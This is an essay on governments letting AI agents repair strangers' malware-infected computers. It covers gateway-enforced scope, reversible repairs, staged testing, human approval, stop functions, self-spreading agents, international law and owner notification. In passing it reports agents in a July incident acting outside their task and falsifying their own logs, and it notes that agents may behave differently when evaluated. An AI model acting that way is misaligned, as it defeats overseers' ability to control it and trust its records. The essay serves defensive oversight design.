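Many security professionals think people are overreacting to the recent incidents. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people are using the incidents as an excuse for predictions of doom. Experts who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said the Hugging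 Face attack used familiar techniques and that familiar defences still apply.

An unreliable agent can be useful if something else limits the damage. Banks, for example, employ clerks who make mistakes, but limit what each can sign. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies should not rely on telling an agent what to avoid, because it can bypass instructions. He said they should use separate controls that make forbidden systems unreachable. The July incident supports this advice, though OpenAI also had controls and they failed.

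However, these experts mostly have in mind an organisation protecting its own network or containing its own agents. An agency repairing strangers' computers controls only its own end of the connection. It can restrict which addresses the agent reaches, which would remove much of the risk of entering the wrong computer, but it has far less control over what happens once the agent is inside. Removing malware often requires administrator privileges, which would also let the agent delete a customer database. The attacker may have disabled the computer's security software, and the owner isn't watching.

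Ordinary controls do a lot to keep an agent away from forbidden devices, but much less to prevent a bad repair on a permitted one.

### Error rates on strangers' devices

None of these tests or incidents measures how often an agent would damage a stranger's working device while repairing it. The simulated networks had no customers, DARPA's contest used planted flaws, and Gray Swan's tasks took place in artificial environments. We can't calculate a failure rate from the November outages because nobody counts the patches that cause no trouble.

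An approving body would need many trials to be confident that an agent's rate of serious errors is low. If the agent repairs 300 test machines without a serious error, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent (3 divided by 300). That could still mean around 100 damaged machines in an operation on 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a serious error.

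This calculation also assumes that the test machines resemble the real ones and that failures are independent. But private computers vary in ways that no laboratory can fully reproduce, and copies of one agent tend to repeat the same mistake, even if they can't communicate, so the true risk could be well above the calculated limit.

Demanding perfection would be unfair, because leaving malware in place also causes harm and the FBI's fixed commands have no published error rate either. The evidence required of an agent should depend on the worst thing it could do with its powers. A few hundred clean trials might be enough for an agent that can only delete files matching a known piece of malware. The current evidence doesn't justify letting an agent restore backups or replace a router's software unless an official approves each such step.

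Agencies could get better evidence of an agent's reliability by testing it with owners' permission. An agency could ask organisations for written consent, as the FBI did with some Coreflood victims, then let the agent repair their infected computers with backups ready and the organisations' own staff present. It could publish how many repairs failed and what they broke.

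## Limiting, testing and stopping the agent

An American agency that let an AI agent repair strangers' computers would go against its own government's advice. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia (the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD), Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. After the Hugging Face attack in July, ASD (2026) repeated that organisations should give agents more freedom only as confidence in the controls grows.

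The guidance is not binding, and it mainly concerns agents that organisations run on their own systems. But using an agent on a clinic's server without the clinic's consent is not low-risk, so an agency would have to show that its safeguards justify an exception.

### A scope that software can enforce

Software can keep an agent to the devices named in a warrant if the agent has no connection of its own to the internet and must send every request through a gateway, a separate program that it cannot change. The gateway carries out a request only if it passes four checks:

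- The device is on the target list.
- The action is on the list of permitted actions.
- The authorisation has not expired.
- The reply will contain only the kinds of data that the authorisation allows.

American agencies recommend something similar for companies that train and test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NSA, CISA and the US standards institute NIST, calls for a strict list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway, and notes that the practices may also suit organisations that use agents. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI.) It also advises developers to tell agents their limits clearly, but to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. The July attack supports both pieces of advice, because those agents knew they were outside their task.

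Internet providers often move an address from one household to another, so a target list of addresses compiled on Monday may point to the wrong router by Friday. The gateway should therefore repeat the test for infection immediately before each entry, using a command that only the malware answers, as the FBI did with the KV botnet. ASD and its partners similarly warn against checking an agent's permissions only at the start and relying on the result afterwards.

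The permitted actions have to be narrow. If one of them is "run any command", the gateway cannot determine what will happen inside the device, and an agent on a family's router could reach the family's laptops. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that can write to any file on a company's machines. When someone asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. An agent that can only delete files with certain digital fingerprints, or block certain ports, could not have carried out the second request. It would be much less flexible, but it could still decide which permitted steps a device needs, and in what order.

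A ban on copying content also limits what the agent may read. The language model usually runs on computers belonging to the agency or an AI company, so when the agent opens a file, its contents are copied off the owner's device. The gateway can return fingerprints, software versions and the names of running programs instead of file contents. This also gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions for the agent, though a file name could still contain one. But the agent could not find malicious code hidden in a customer database, and would have to leave that server to a person with authority to look.

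These checks add only a fraction of a second to each step. The agent waits longer when it finds another infected device that isn't covered, because someone with legal authority has to add it first.

### An idea from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) adapt the idea in *SecODD* for agents that defend an organisation's own network. Their version specifies which machines the agent may act on, when, near what kinds of data and with which actions. In their example, an agent may isolate a test machine during normal supervised hours, but it may not touch services that customers use or cancel everyone's login credentials at once.

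In one hypothetical failure, an agent sees files being renamed in bulk, mistakes an approved migration for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. In another, a clock drifts during maintenance, so people's one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out the whole organisation.

Both agents lacked information that somebody in the organisation had. A state agent working on a stranger's computer would nearly always lack such information, since officials do not know when a clinic moves its files or runs its payroll. They could avoid office hours and tell the agent to leave alone any machine that is behaving unusually, but an attacker's activity also looks unusual. The domain would therefore be less precise for strangers' computers than for an organisation's own.

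Kang and colleagues also let the domain widen in an emergency, for example when there are strong signs of ransomware and the system has recently passed an integrity check. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself, but in a warrant it would expand the state's power without a judge's decision, based on signs an attacker can fake. Any widening should therefore require new approval from whoever approved the operation.

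### Repairs the owner can undo

In the August gym-booking case, the AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Officials will sometimes fail to prevent such mistakes, so they should prefer reversible repairs.

The usual way to reverse a change to a home router is a factory reset. Holding down the reset button restores the factory settings but generally leaves the firmware, the built-in software that runs the router, unchanged. A reset therefore removes a firewall rule that officials added but not a patch they installed, so an owner whose router malfunctions after a patch may have no easy way to restore the old firmware.

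A reset also erases the owner's settings, such as the Wi-Fi password, and the Justice Department warned after the Moobot operation that it may restore the default password that let the attacker in. Owners who only want to remove the FBI's rule can do so from the router's settings page without losing their other settings.

Servers have no button that undoes changes, so the agent has to prepare a way to reverse its changes before it makes them. It can move a suspicious file to a locked folder instead of deleting it, and save the old settings next to the new ones. The file and the old settings should stay on the owner's machine, because otherwise the state would be copying data. For changes that might cut the connection, some professional network equipment has a timer that restores the old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes. Cheap home routers rarely have one.

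Preparing all this takes time, and backing up a large database could take hours. Kang and colleagues would also make operators rehearse each reversal, and would suspend the agent's authority if the rehearsal fails or takes too long. The delay is worth accepting when the owner has not consented. Officials should choose a less thorough repair if it is easier to undo, because the owner can finish the job later.

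### Testing and staged release

Tests on the affected router models, like those the Justice Department described in April, cover most of what can go wrong with a fixed command. An agent needs many test runs on each model, with the varied settings that owners choose. The tests should include devices that nobody can repair remotely and devices on which an attacker has left hidden instructions. The independent advisers whom Edgar wants courts to consult could choose these cases, so that the agency doesn't design its own tests. If the agency changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, it has to test again.

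Laboratory results will still not be enough, partly because, as ASD and its partners warn, agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agency should therefore start with a few real devices. When the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once in July 2024, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, far more than a staged release would have.

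An agency repairing 10,000 routers might start with 50, then repair 500, then 2,000 and then the rest, waiting two days after each of the first three stages. The first 50 should belong to owners who have agreed, because officials can see from outside whether a router responds, but only the household knows whether its baby monitor still works. A fault that affects one router in a hundred would more often than not fail to appear among the first 50, so the agency needs to monitor the later stages too.

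The agency should write the rules for stopping the operation before it begins, while nobody is under pressure to finish. It should stop at once if any data is lost or the agent enters an unlisted device. Routers that go offline are harder to interpret, because people unplug them for many reasons. The agency can compare the repaired routers with infected ones it has not yet reached, and stop if a clearly larger share of the repaired ones go offline.

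Near-misses should count as well. NIST, NSA and CISA define these as events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. If an agent keeps asking the gateway for a device that isn't on the list, the gateway has worked, but the requests reveal a problem with the agent. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the three agencies also want a company's senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, and to take part only after hearing the risks.

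The six days this plan adds hardly matter for a botnet that has existed for years, but a fast worm could do most of its damage in that time. The pressure to skip stages will grow. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and reach more organisations. But it adds that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, and it mostly advises patching promptly and taking systems off the internet. In an emergency, a provider's block or a tested fixed command is a better choice than an agent that hasn't completed its trials.

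### What needs a person's approval

ASD and its partners recommend human approval where a mistake could do serious harm, for example before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. They want the designers or operators to decide which steps need approval, never the agent, because it could treat a dangerous step as routine. For repairs without the owner's consent, a person should have to approve restarting a service, restoring a backup, replacing firmware and any other step that has no tested way to undo it. If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should leave the device alone.

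Reviewing an agent's proposed actions takes a lot of staff time. Suppose an agent proposes repairs for 10,000 different servers under an American warrant that lasts 14 days, or ten working days. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day could work 60 hours in that period, so the agency would need 28 reviewers. Two reviewers could spend only about 43 seconds on each server.

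An agency can reduce the number of reviewers it needs in two ways. It can require human approval only for risky steps. If 5 percent of the servers need such a step and each review takes 20 minutes, three people can do the work, or six if high-impact actions need two approvals, as Kang and colleagues propose. The agency can also have the agent group similar machines, so that an official approves one plan for each group. This works better for routers than for servers, which vary more.

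Kang and colleagues would show reviewers which machines a proposed step affects, how uncertain the agent is, the likely consequences and whether anyone can reverse the step. But someone who has approved 300 good proposals may not read the next one closely. Airport scanners sometimes insert fake images of weapons to keep screeners alert, and an agency could similarly insert deliberately bad proposals. If reviewers approve too many of these, the operation should pause.

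According to Johnson, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests because there is so much data. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. A second model can be useful for ranking proposals for human review, but it is a poor substitute for human approval, especially if it is a copy of the first and likely to make the same mistakes.

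### Stopping the agent and recording its work

A stop function must work even if the agent ignores it, so it should be built into the gateway. When an official halts the operation, the gateway refuses all further requests and cancels the agent's credentials. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to halt, in case one fails. The second could be disconnecting the servers that run the model. Someone outside the operation, such as a duty officer at an oversight commission, should be able to use either.

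Stopping the agent suddenly can do damage. If it is halted after removing an infected program but before restoring the clean version, the owner's website may stay down. Each step should therefore leave the device working, and the gateway should have a command ready to finish or reverse any step that a halt interrupts.

Agents keep working until an official notices a problem and uses the stop function. If they repair 1,000 devices a minute and the official takes five minutes to act, they will have reached 5,000 devices. A limit of ten a minute would reduce that to 50, but repairing 10,000 devices would then take almost 17 hours. For most clean-ups, the added safety is worth the delay. Nayak and colleagues note the same problem in automated defence generally, which often lacks a real-time override because its value lies in its speed.

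The gateway should also keep the logs, because some of the July agents experimented with falsifying their own records. It can record each command, the device's reply, and the versions of the model and instructions that produced the command. For high-impact work, Kang and colleagues recommend sending this record through a one-way channel so that nothing on the agent's side can edit it. In their scheme, an incident passes the evidence check if at least 95 percent of the required records survive. That threshold is too lenient for strangers' computers, since the missing records might include the command that wiped a server.

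Complete logs can conflict with the ban on copying content. If the agent reads a patient's letter, a full record of its work contains the letter. This is another reason to keep content away from the agent. If an official has allowed the agent to read a file, the log can record the file's fingerprint, which proves which file the agent read without revealing the text.

### Eight guardrails for hired hackers

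In August 2026 a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed eight guardrails in Just Security for the new American programme of private hacking, in case companies use AI agents in it:

1. Test each AI system thoroughly on realistic, secure simulated networks.
2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for use and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. Congressional committees would hear of every decision and the reasons for it.
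3. Monitor the system in real time, in testing and in use.
4. Build in ways to intervene, restrict the system or shut it down, and train the operators.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can tamper with.
6. Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, including the risk of losing control.
7. Punish companies more severely if they break their contracts or are negligent or reckless when using AI.
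8. Require stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits, with as much public disclosure as possible.

Unlike a gateway, the proposals on certification, penalties and reporting give particular people a reason to care whether the controls work. But certification would be slow, and if a company updates its model every few weeks, officials may always be certifying an old one. The paper supports relaxing the guardrails if methods of controlling AI improve.

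The list was written for operations against foreign criminals and is incomplete for repairs. It does not cover whether anyone can undo the agent's changes, and it gives the owner of a hijacked computer no role.

### Scoring human control

Nayak and colleagues try to measure how much control people have over an autonomous cyber weapon. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five questions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. They also imagine a well-governed defensive system with a kill switch, a public legal review and logs that legislators check within 30 days.

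| Question | Weight | Score of the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state understand how the system behaves? | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Can it list the targets in advance? | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Can an operator stop the system at any time? | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Is there time to step in before an action becomes irreversible? | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Can an outside body review a log of every action? | 0.10 | 0.95 |

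The weighted total is 0.91. The pass mark depends on *p*, the probability that the target is civilian (strictly, the target most likely to be civilian):

pass mark = 0.70 × *p* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

The question about stopping the system has a weight of 0.30, and the other four questions together have a weight of 0.70. *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets it at 15, which makes the second part of the pass mark 0.28. If *p* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875 and the invented system passes. It still passes if *p* is 0.90, but it fails for a wholly civilian target, where the pass mark is 0.98.

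Even the one pass is doubtful, because three independent raters scored that system at only 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 mark. The raters were separate copies of a language model, but the paper acknowledges that its one example of adequate control did not hold up. On those scores, the system would pass only if *p* were below about 0.75.

This test would rule out every system in the paper, because nearly all the computers in a clean-up are civilian. It is a poor test for repairs because the formula comes from the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian targets, whereas a repair is supposed to leave the civilian better off. It also requires the same minimum score for deleting one malicious file as for wiping a hospital's server. The paper describes its weights and its value for *R* as illustrative, and it never shows why an 85 percent chance of hitting a civilian should require a score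 of exactly 0.85 on logging.

The five questions are more useful than the total score. A system with perfect scores on everything else could pass the 0.875 threshold with only 0.60 for stopping, so the paper also checks each score separately. A judge could ask an agency the same questions and refuse the application if any one answer was bad.

### Agents that spread by themselves

All of these safeguards depend on the agent running on the agency's computers. If an agent copies itself from one private device to the next, its actions no longer pass through the gateway. Each copy finds new targets from the device it is on, so officials cannot list them in advance. A stop command has to reach every copy, including one on a laptop that has been switched off for a month, and the logs are stored on machines that the agency does not control.

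State-made worms have gone wrong in this way. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released through Ukrainian tax software in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. Nayak and colleagues score it 0.15 for predictable targets and note that it had no built-in way to abort. WannaCry, which governments attribute to North Korea, scores 0.10 and had a kill switch, though apparently by accident. Both worms were weapons, and neither used AI. A repair worm would be meant to help, but an AI agent that chose a new method for each machine would be even harder to predict.

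Designers could give each copy an expiry date, a limit on further copies and a list of permitted networks. But these limits would run on computers that an attacker may already control, and the attacker could change a copy's clock, or capture the copy and reuse it. A stricter design would require every copy to get approval from the agency's gateway before each step, which would restore most of the agency's control but remove most of the speed that made spreading attractive.

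Officials can disable all copies of the agent by switching off the language model if it runs on the agency's servers, but not if the copies carry the model with them or run it on the machines they enter. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored.

Legislators should prohibit self-spreading agents on third-party computers outright, because nobody who approves one can know whose computers it will enter. Their one real advantage is that they can reach devices behind a router that officials cannot contact from outside, but those are the laptops and phones on people's home networks, where the state has the least justification for entering without consent.

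## Handling computers in other countries

A warrant or statute gives officials authority only under their own country's law. If an AI agent run by the FBI deletes malware from a laptop in Brazil, the deletion may break Brazilian criminal law, and the United States may be accountable to Brazil even if the laptop works perfectly afterwards. The problem will come up often. Recorded Future reports that 99.4 percent of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses.

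An IP address is only a rough guide to a computer's location. It works well for a home router on a domestic provider's network, but badly for a laptop whose owner uses a VPN, which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, or for a cloud server that a hosting company can move between data centres. An office in Lyon may appear to be in Frankfurt because it reaches the internet through its parent company's connection there. Sometimes officials learn the location only after they have acted, as the FBI did in the Playpen case, where the computers turned out to be in 120 countries.

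### Whether entry alone breaches sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to govern its own territory, and states disagree about whether entering a computer there without permission violates it. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems, or any effect produced on French territory by digital means, may breach French sovereignty. Iran has said much the same about intrusions.

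Yamaguchi (2025), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes other positions in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*. China considers unauthorised penetration a possible breach, and the African Union's 2024 common position treats even access with trivial effects as a breach. Germany and Canada hold that an operation with negligible effects is not a breach.

Britain treats sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a standalone rule that a state can breach, and the United States has given this view some support. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes a survey that found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position, individually or through a joint EU declaration. Most would probably say that an operation breaches sovereignty if it causes substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, but not if its effects are negligible.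 They would judge anything in between case by case.

Deleting one malicious file from a router is probably negligible on this view, but disabling a server that 200 businesses share may well not be. Police face a further difficulty because international law has long barred a state from enforcing its laws on another's territory without consent, as the Permanent Court of International Justice said in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A detective who secretly searches a flat abroad breaks that rule even if nothing is disturbed. Officials could argue that a remote command is different, but they would have to deny that they were doing police work abroad while relying on a domestic police power to do it.

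### What the cybercrime treaties allow

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, gives police narrow powers to access data across borders. They can read publicly available data wherever it is stored, and they can obtain private data from another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it voluntarily agrees. An Ohio company could therefore let the FBI copy files from its server in the Netherlands.

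The rule does not mention deleting or changing anything, and it does not help when nobody has asked the owner for consent. The drafters explained that they were neither authorising nor ruling out other kinds of access, so the treaty does not settle the dispute about sovereignty.

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It has no equivalent rule, and it expressly gives states no right to exercise powers in another country that are reserved for that country's authorities. Both treaties require members to keep a contact point that is available at all hours. These offices mainly help with evidence and may have no power to clean a computer, but they can find out who does.

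### Who answers for the agent

Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. If police run an agent and it enters a router in Poland that nobody approved as a target, their state is responsible for the entry, even if nobody intended the software to go that far. Csernatoni and Pawlak agree that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but they expect responsibility to be harder to establish when an agent picks targets or escalates by itself.

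A state is still responsible if it hires a company to do the work, and NATO's members agree on this, according to ComplexDiscovery. The United States would therefore have to answer for operations it approves under the August 2026 memorandum. Its responsibility would be more open to dispute if a company's agent did something outside the approved plan, because a state's responsibility for private parties often depends on what it instructed or controlled.

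### Countermeasures and necessity

If one state wrongs another, international law allows the injured state to temporarily break an obligation it owes the wrongdoer in order to make the wrongdoer stop. These countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

Countermeasures could justify disabling a server that a foreign intelligence service runs on its own territory. They are harder to justify against third-party computers. If Russian officers hijack a router in Kraków to attack Japan, Poland has done nothing wrong that would justify countermeasures against it. They are also harder to justify against ordinary criminals, whose attacks are not acts of a state unless a state is behind them.

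Yamaguchi suggests getting round this with the duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful attacks. Japan could treat a breach of that duty as the wrong that justifies its response. Most NATO members regard the duty as binding online, though Britain and the United States do not. But Poland cannot breach the duty without knowing about the router, so Japan would normally have to tell Poland first. Poland might then get the router cleaned.

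A plea of necessity can excuse action against a country that has done nothing wrong, and a Japanese government panel thought it would be easier to use than countermeasures. But it applies only if the state is protecting an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, has no other way to do so, and has not contributed substantially to the danger. The Dutch government's examples of sufficient danger are a complete loss of internet access and a severe blow to financial markets.

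Most clean-ups would fail this test. PlugX had infected computers for years, and nobody expected a disaster in any particular week. The Japanese government told the Diet that acting against dormant malware can be urgent if the malware regularly contacts its command server, because the attacker could strike at any time. Yamaguchi thinks this could count as imminent danger. That stretches "imminent" too far, since most botnets contact their servers regularly and the danger would count as imminent for years. A state can also often block the hostile traffic on its own networks, in which case entering a foreign computer isn't the only way to stop it.

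### Three national practices

| Practice | What happens to an infected device abroad | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|
| FBI clean-ups under warrants | The FBI leaves it alone | Nobody needs to |
| French-led PlugX clean-up | The server cleans it if its country selects that network | The country where the device is |
| Japanese neutralisation | Police or soldiers may act on it | Japanese authorities only |

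The FBI's approach avoids most disputes but leaves a botnet's foreign computers for others to deal with. The PlugX warrants, for example, covered only computers in the United States, according to the Justice Department. Even this approach may involve contact with foreign devices. In the KV operation, Yamaguchi explains, the FBI picked out the American routers from infected routers around the world. A government that takes the strict view might object to the query the FBI used to find them.

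This restraint applies to the FBI's warrants and isn't general American policy. The August memorandum lets companies act abroad without a court order, and US Cyber Command reportedly took a Russian troll farm offline during the 2018 midterm elections.

Through its PlugX portal, France dealt with sovereignty by getting each foreign government's consent, but few governments took part. The malware had appeared in more than 170 countries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in cleaning them and ten went ahead with the cleanup.

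France had been less careful with Retadup in July 2019. The published accounts of that clean-up don't mention asking permission from the countries where most of the infected computers were. In September the French armed forces ministry published the strict view of sovereignty. By that standard, France may have breached the sovereignty of much of Latin America, although no government there seems likely to complain.

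Japan is prepared to act on computers abroad without the other country's consent. The amended Police Duties Execution Act treats a computer as foreign unless there are reasonable grounds to think it is in Japan. Only officers of the National Police Agency, not local police, may act on such a computer. They must consult the foreign minister first, even if they skip the oversight commission's approval in an emergency.

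Under guidelines from December 2025, Japan's National Security Council also considers the policy for any action against computers abroad. The council typically looks at a whole campaign of attacks, and officials then decide on the individual operations. Everyone involved works for the Japanese government, and neither the act nor the guidelines require anyone to ask the other country's government for permission or to notify it.

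### When the agent cannot tell where a device is

Suppose an agent has a list of 10,000 infected devices that all appear to be domestic, and the location data is wrong for 2 percent of them. It will enter 200 computers in other countries. A legislature could require the agent to stop whenever a device's location is in doubt, or let it proceed if the likely harm is minor.

If an agent stops whenever a computer may be abroad, it will leave some infected domestic devices untouched. An attacker who learned of the rule could also make a hijacked computer look foreign by sending its traffic through a VPN. The rule will probably miss few home routers, because a domestic provider can usually confirm which customer has the IP address. It would miss a larger share of laptops and rented servers.

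Letting the agent proceed when harm is minor would be faster, and Germany and Canada might not object. But the agent would have to predict the harm without knowing what the computer is for, and finding out might require going further into it. The agent also could not know which country's view of sovereignty applied. If the computer might be in either Canada or China, the agent could not assume that minor effects make entry lawful.

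Stopping is the better default, so the gateway should refuse any change to a device until officials have confirmed that it is in their own country. In the meantime, they can ask domestic providers to block its traffic and ask for help from the country where it probably is. If the agent discovers while working that a device is abroad, it should leave the device in working order, stop, and report what it has done. The August memorandum already requires something similar of companies that accidentally target an American.

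One exception may be justified. If malware contacts a server that officials lawfully control and has a tested self-delete command, sending that command poses very little risk to the computer's owner, whatever country the computer is in. A government might accept the remaining legal risk, but a minister should make that decision, and the operation should use only a fixed command.

### How another state could recognise a repair

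A repair and an act of sabotage can begin the same way, so an engineer at a foreign power company who finds an unknown user logged in with administrator rights has no reason to assume that the user is there to help. An AI agent makes the two harder to tell apart, because before deciding what to fix it may list files, test connections and examine neighbouring machines, as a spy would.

The Japanese government told the Diet that neutralisation would not escalate a conflict, because it did not expect to cause physical damage or stop a server from working. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that officials might flood an attacker's server until it fails. Japan Press Weekly warns that action against a foreign server could be considered a pre-emptive act of war. This warning is much too strong for deleting malware, since states generally judge whether an act is a use of force by comparing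 its effects with those of conventional weapons. But the other state could still take the deletion for espionage and retaliate.

The best way to avoid this is to tell the other country's cybersecurity agency beforehand and give it the list of devices and the commands. Its engineers could test a fixed command. To check an agent, they would need the list of permitted actions and, afterwards, the full logs. The state doing the repair could also digitally sign each command so that others could check who sent it.

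Some governments would pass the warning to the attacker. A state could then publish a digital fingerprint of its sealed plan before acting and release the plan later. This would prove that the state had not invented its explanation after getting caught, but not that the agent had followed the plan. Yamaguchi recommends testing in advance and, after action against a foreign state's organisations, publishing the reasons and the legal assessment.

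Acting on some computers is too dangerous even if the state has a good explanation ready. Csernatoni and Pawlak want international limits on autonomous operations against hospitals, other critical civilian infrastructure and systems used to command nuclear weapons. The gateway can block the known IP addresses of these targets, but a hijacked router inside a hospital may have an ordinary commercial address, which the gateway would not block.

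### Joint authorisation among allies

If a group of allies agreed in advance to let each other clean certain devices, it would matter much less which of their countries a device was in. A state's consent removes the sovereignty objection, so the allies would not have to justify the cleaning as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. They could also share the cost of testing and act on the same day, before an attacker could move from one country's machines to another's.

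Governments are protective of their own hackers even within alliances, which suggests that they would be reluctant to give foreign ones free access to their citizens' computers. C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026) describes how NATO members supply offensive cyber effects to the alliance. They volunteer case by case and keep full national control over planning and carrying out each operation.

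CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* proposes a smaller group of willing European countries whose operations could count as countermeasures. That might justify operations against a hostile state, but it would not justify entering routers in an innocent country. The law is also unsettled on whether countries that haven't been attacked may join in countermeasures. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and France rejected the idea the same year.

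Joint approval could also weaken protection for owners. If one country's approval counted everywhere, officials would have an incentive to apply where the rules were loosest. A German family could lose the protection of a court order because a prosecutor in another country had approved the operation. The agreement would also not cover infected computers in countries outside the group.

A workable agreement would therefore be limited in scope. Each country would approve in advance the use of a tested command to remove named malware, exclude networks it considers too sensitive, and keep an official on duty who could halt the work on its territory. Its courts would still give any approval its law requires. An agent could sort the infected devices by country and prepare the requests, but any repair beyond the agreed command would need approval from an official in the country where the device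 is.

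## Telling owners, paying for damage and reporting

Owners who don't know that officials entered their computer can't reverse the officials' changes, link a later fault to those changes or ask for compensation. American law only requires the FBI to try to tell the owner.

### Reasonable efforts, after a delay

Under Rule 41, officers who search a computer remotely must make "reasonable efforts" to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they took. They may use any method likely to reach the owner, including email.

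A judge can let them wait. According to the FBI's application in the KV case, three conditions apply:

- There is reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could have an adverse result, such as seriously jeopardising the investigation.
- The warrant does not let officers seize physical property, communications or stored data, unless the judge finds the seizure reasonably necessary.
- Officers give notice within 30 days, or later if the facts justify it.

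The condition about physical property may explain why the KV warrant states that nothing tangible will be seized. The delay would have been harder to justify if the FBI had proposed taking the routers themselves.

In the PlugX case, the FBI obtained its first warrant in August 2024 and asked to delay notifying owners until 11 January 2025. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* quotes the FBI as saying that removing the malware could take weeks, and that publicity might prompt the hackers to change it and do more damage to computers the FBI had not yet reached. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned at the start could have waited more than four months to be told.

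Secrecy makes sense while an attacker can still respond. It made less sense for PlugX, because Sekoia had announced in April 2024 that it controlled the server and the Paris prosecutor had announced the French clean-up in July, so hackers who followed the news already knew about both. A judge should end the delay once the attacker could do very little with the information.

### How many owners find out

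In the KV case the FBI planned to send the warrant and receipt to the internet provider and ask the provider to pass them on. It also planned to post notices on its own website and the Justice Department's, explaining that owners could reverse the changes.

The FBI has not said publicly how many owners such notices reach. The provider has to work out who was using the address on the day from records that it may delete after some months, so a long delay can keep the notice from reaching the owner. The customer then has to read the email and believe it, and an unexpected email with a search warrant attached looks rather like a scam. In the Japanese study, only 5 percent of owners noticed the warning email. At that rate, American owners would have seen about 200 of the 4,258 PlugX notices.

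People who never learned about an operation could not object to it, so a lack of complaints is only limited reassurance. Shoba Pillay, the former prosecutor, for example, told CyberScoop in 2022 that she had heard of no "pushback or risks" from earlier botnet takedowns.

Using an AI agent would make it harder to notify owners. When the FBI sends every router the same command, one web page can tell all the owners what happened. If an agent repairs 300 servers, each in a different way, each owner needs a separate account of what it changed and how to undo it. The agency could leave this account on the device, for example as a message on the administrator's login page, with a reference number that the owner can check on an official website. Whoever manages the machine would then see the message even if the provider did nothing.

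Japan does not announce individual neutralisations, as Jxck explains. Officials could still tell an owner privately, but an owner they miss has no public notice from which to learn what happened. Secrecy is reasonable for a server run by a foreign intelligence service, since an announcement would reveal how Japan found it, but it is hard to defend for a hijacked router in Osaka once the attack is over. American courts have released the FBI's applications with the sensitive technical passages blacked out, which shows that a government can explain an operation without publishing its methods.

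Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told TechTarget that the prompt release of the PlugX documents was good. He still found it "deeply disturbing" that a court could let the government enter people's computers based on its own idea of what was best for them.

### Claims against the American government

No court seems to have ruled on a claim for damage from one of these clean-ups. An American owner's main route would be the Federal Tort Claims Act.

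The US Federal Tort Claims Act makes the federal government liable for its employees' negligence if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. The owner has two years to file a claim with the agency, and can sue if the agency rejects it or doesn't answer within six months.

The Act has a large exception for "discretionary" functions. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice, and whether it was the kind that involves public policy. The decision to use an AI agent, or to test it on 300 machines instead of 3,000, would probably fall within the exception. Ignoring a binding rule that someone must approve every restart would not, because the employee had no choice. Specific, binding rules therefore help owners by making it harder for the government to rely on the exception when officials break them.

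The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Martin v. United States* (2025). FBI agents raided the wrong house near Atlanta after a navigation device led one of them there. The Court revived the family's lawsuit but told the lower court to reconsider whether the discretionary exception applied. An official who sent an agent to the wrong router because of an outdated address list could raise a similar defence.

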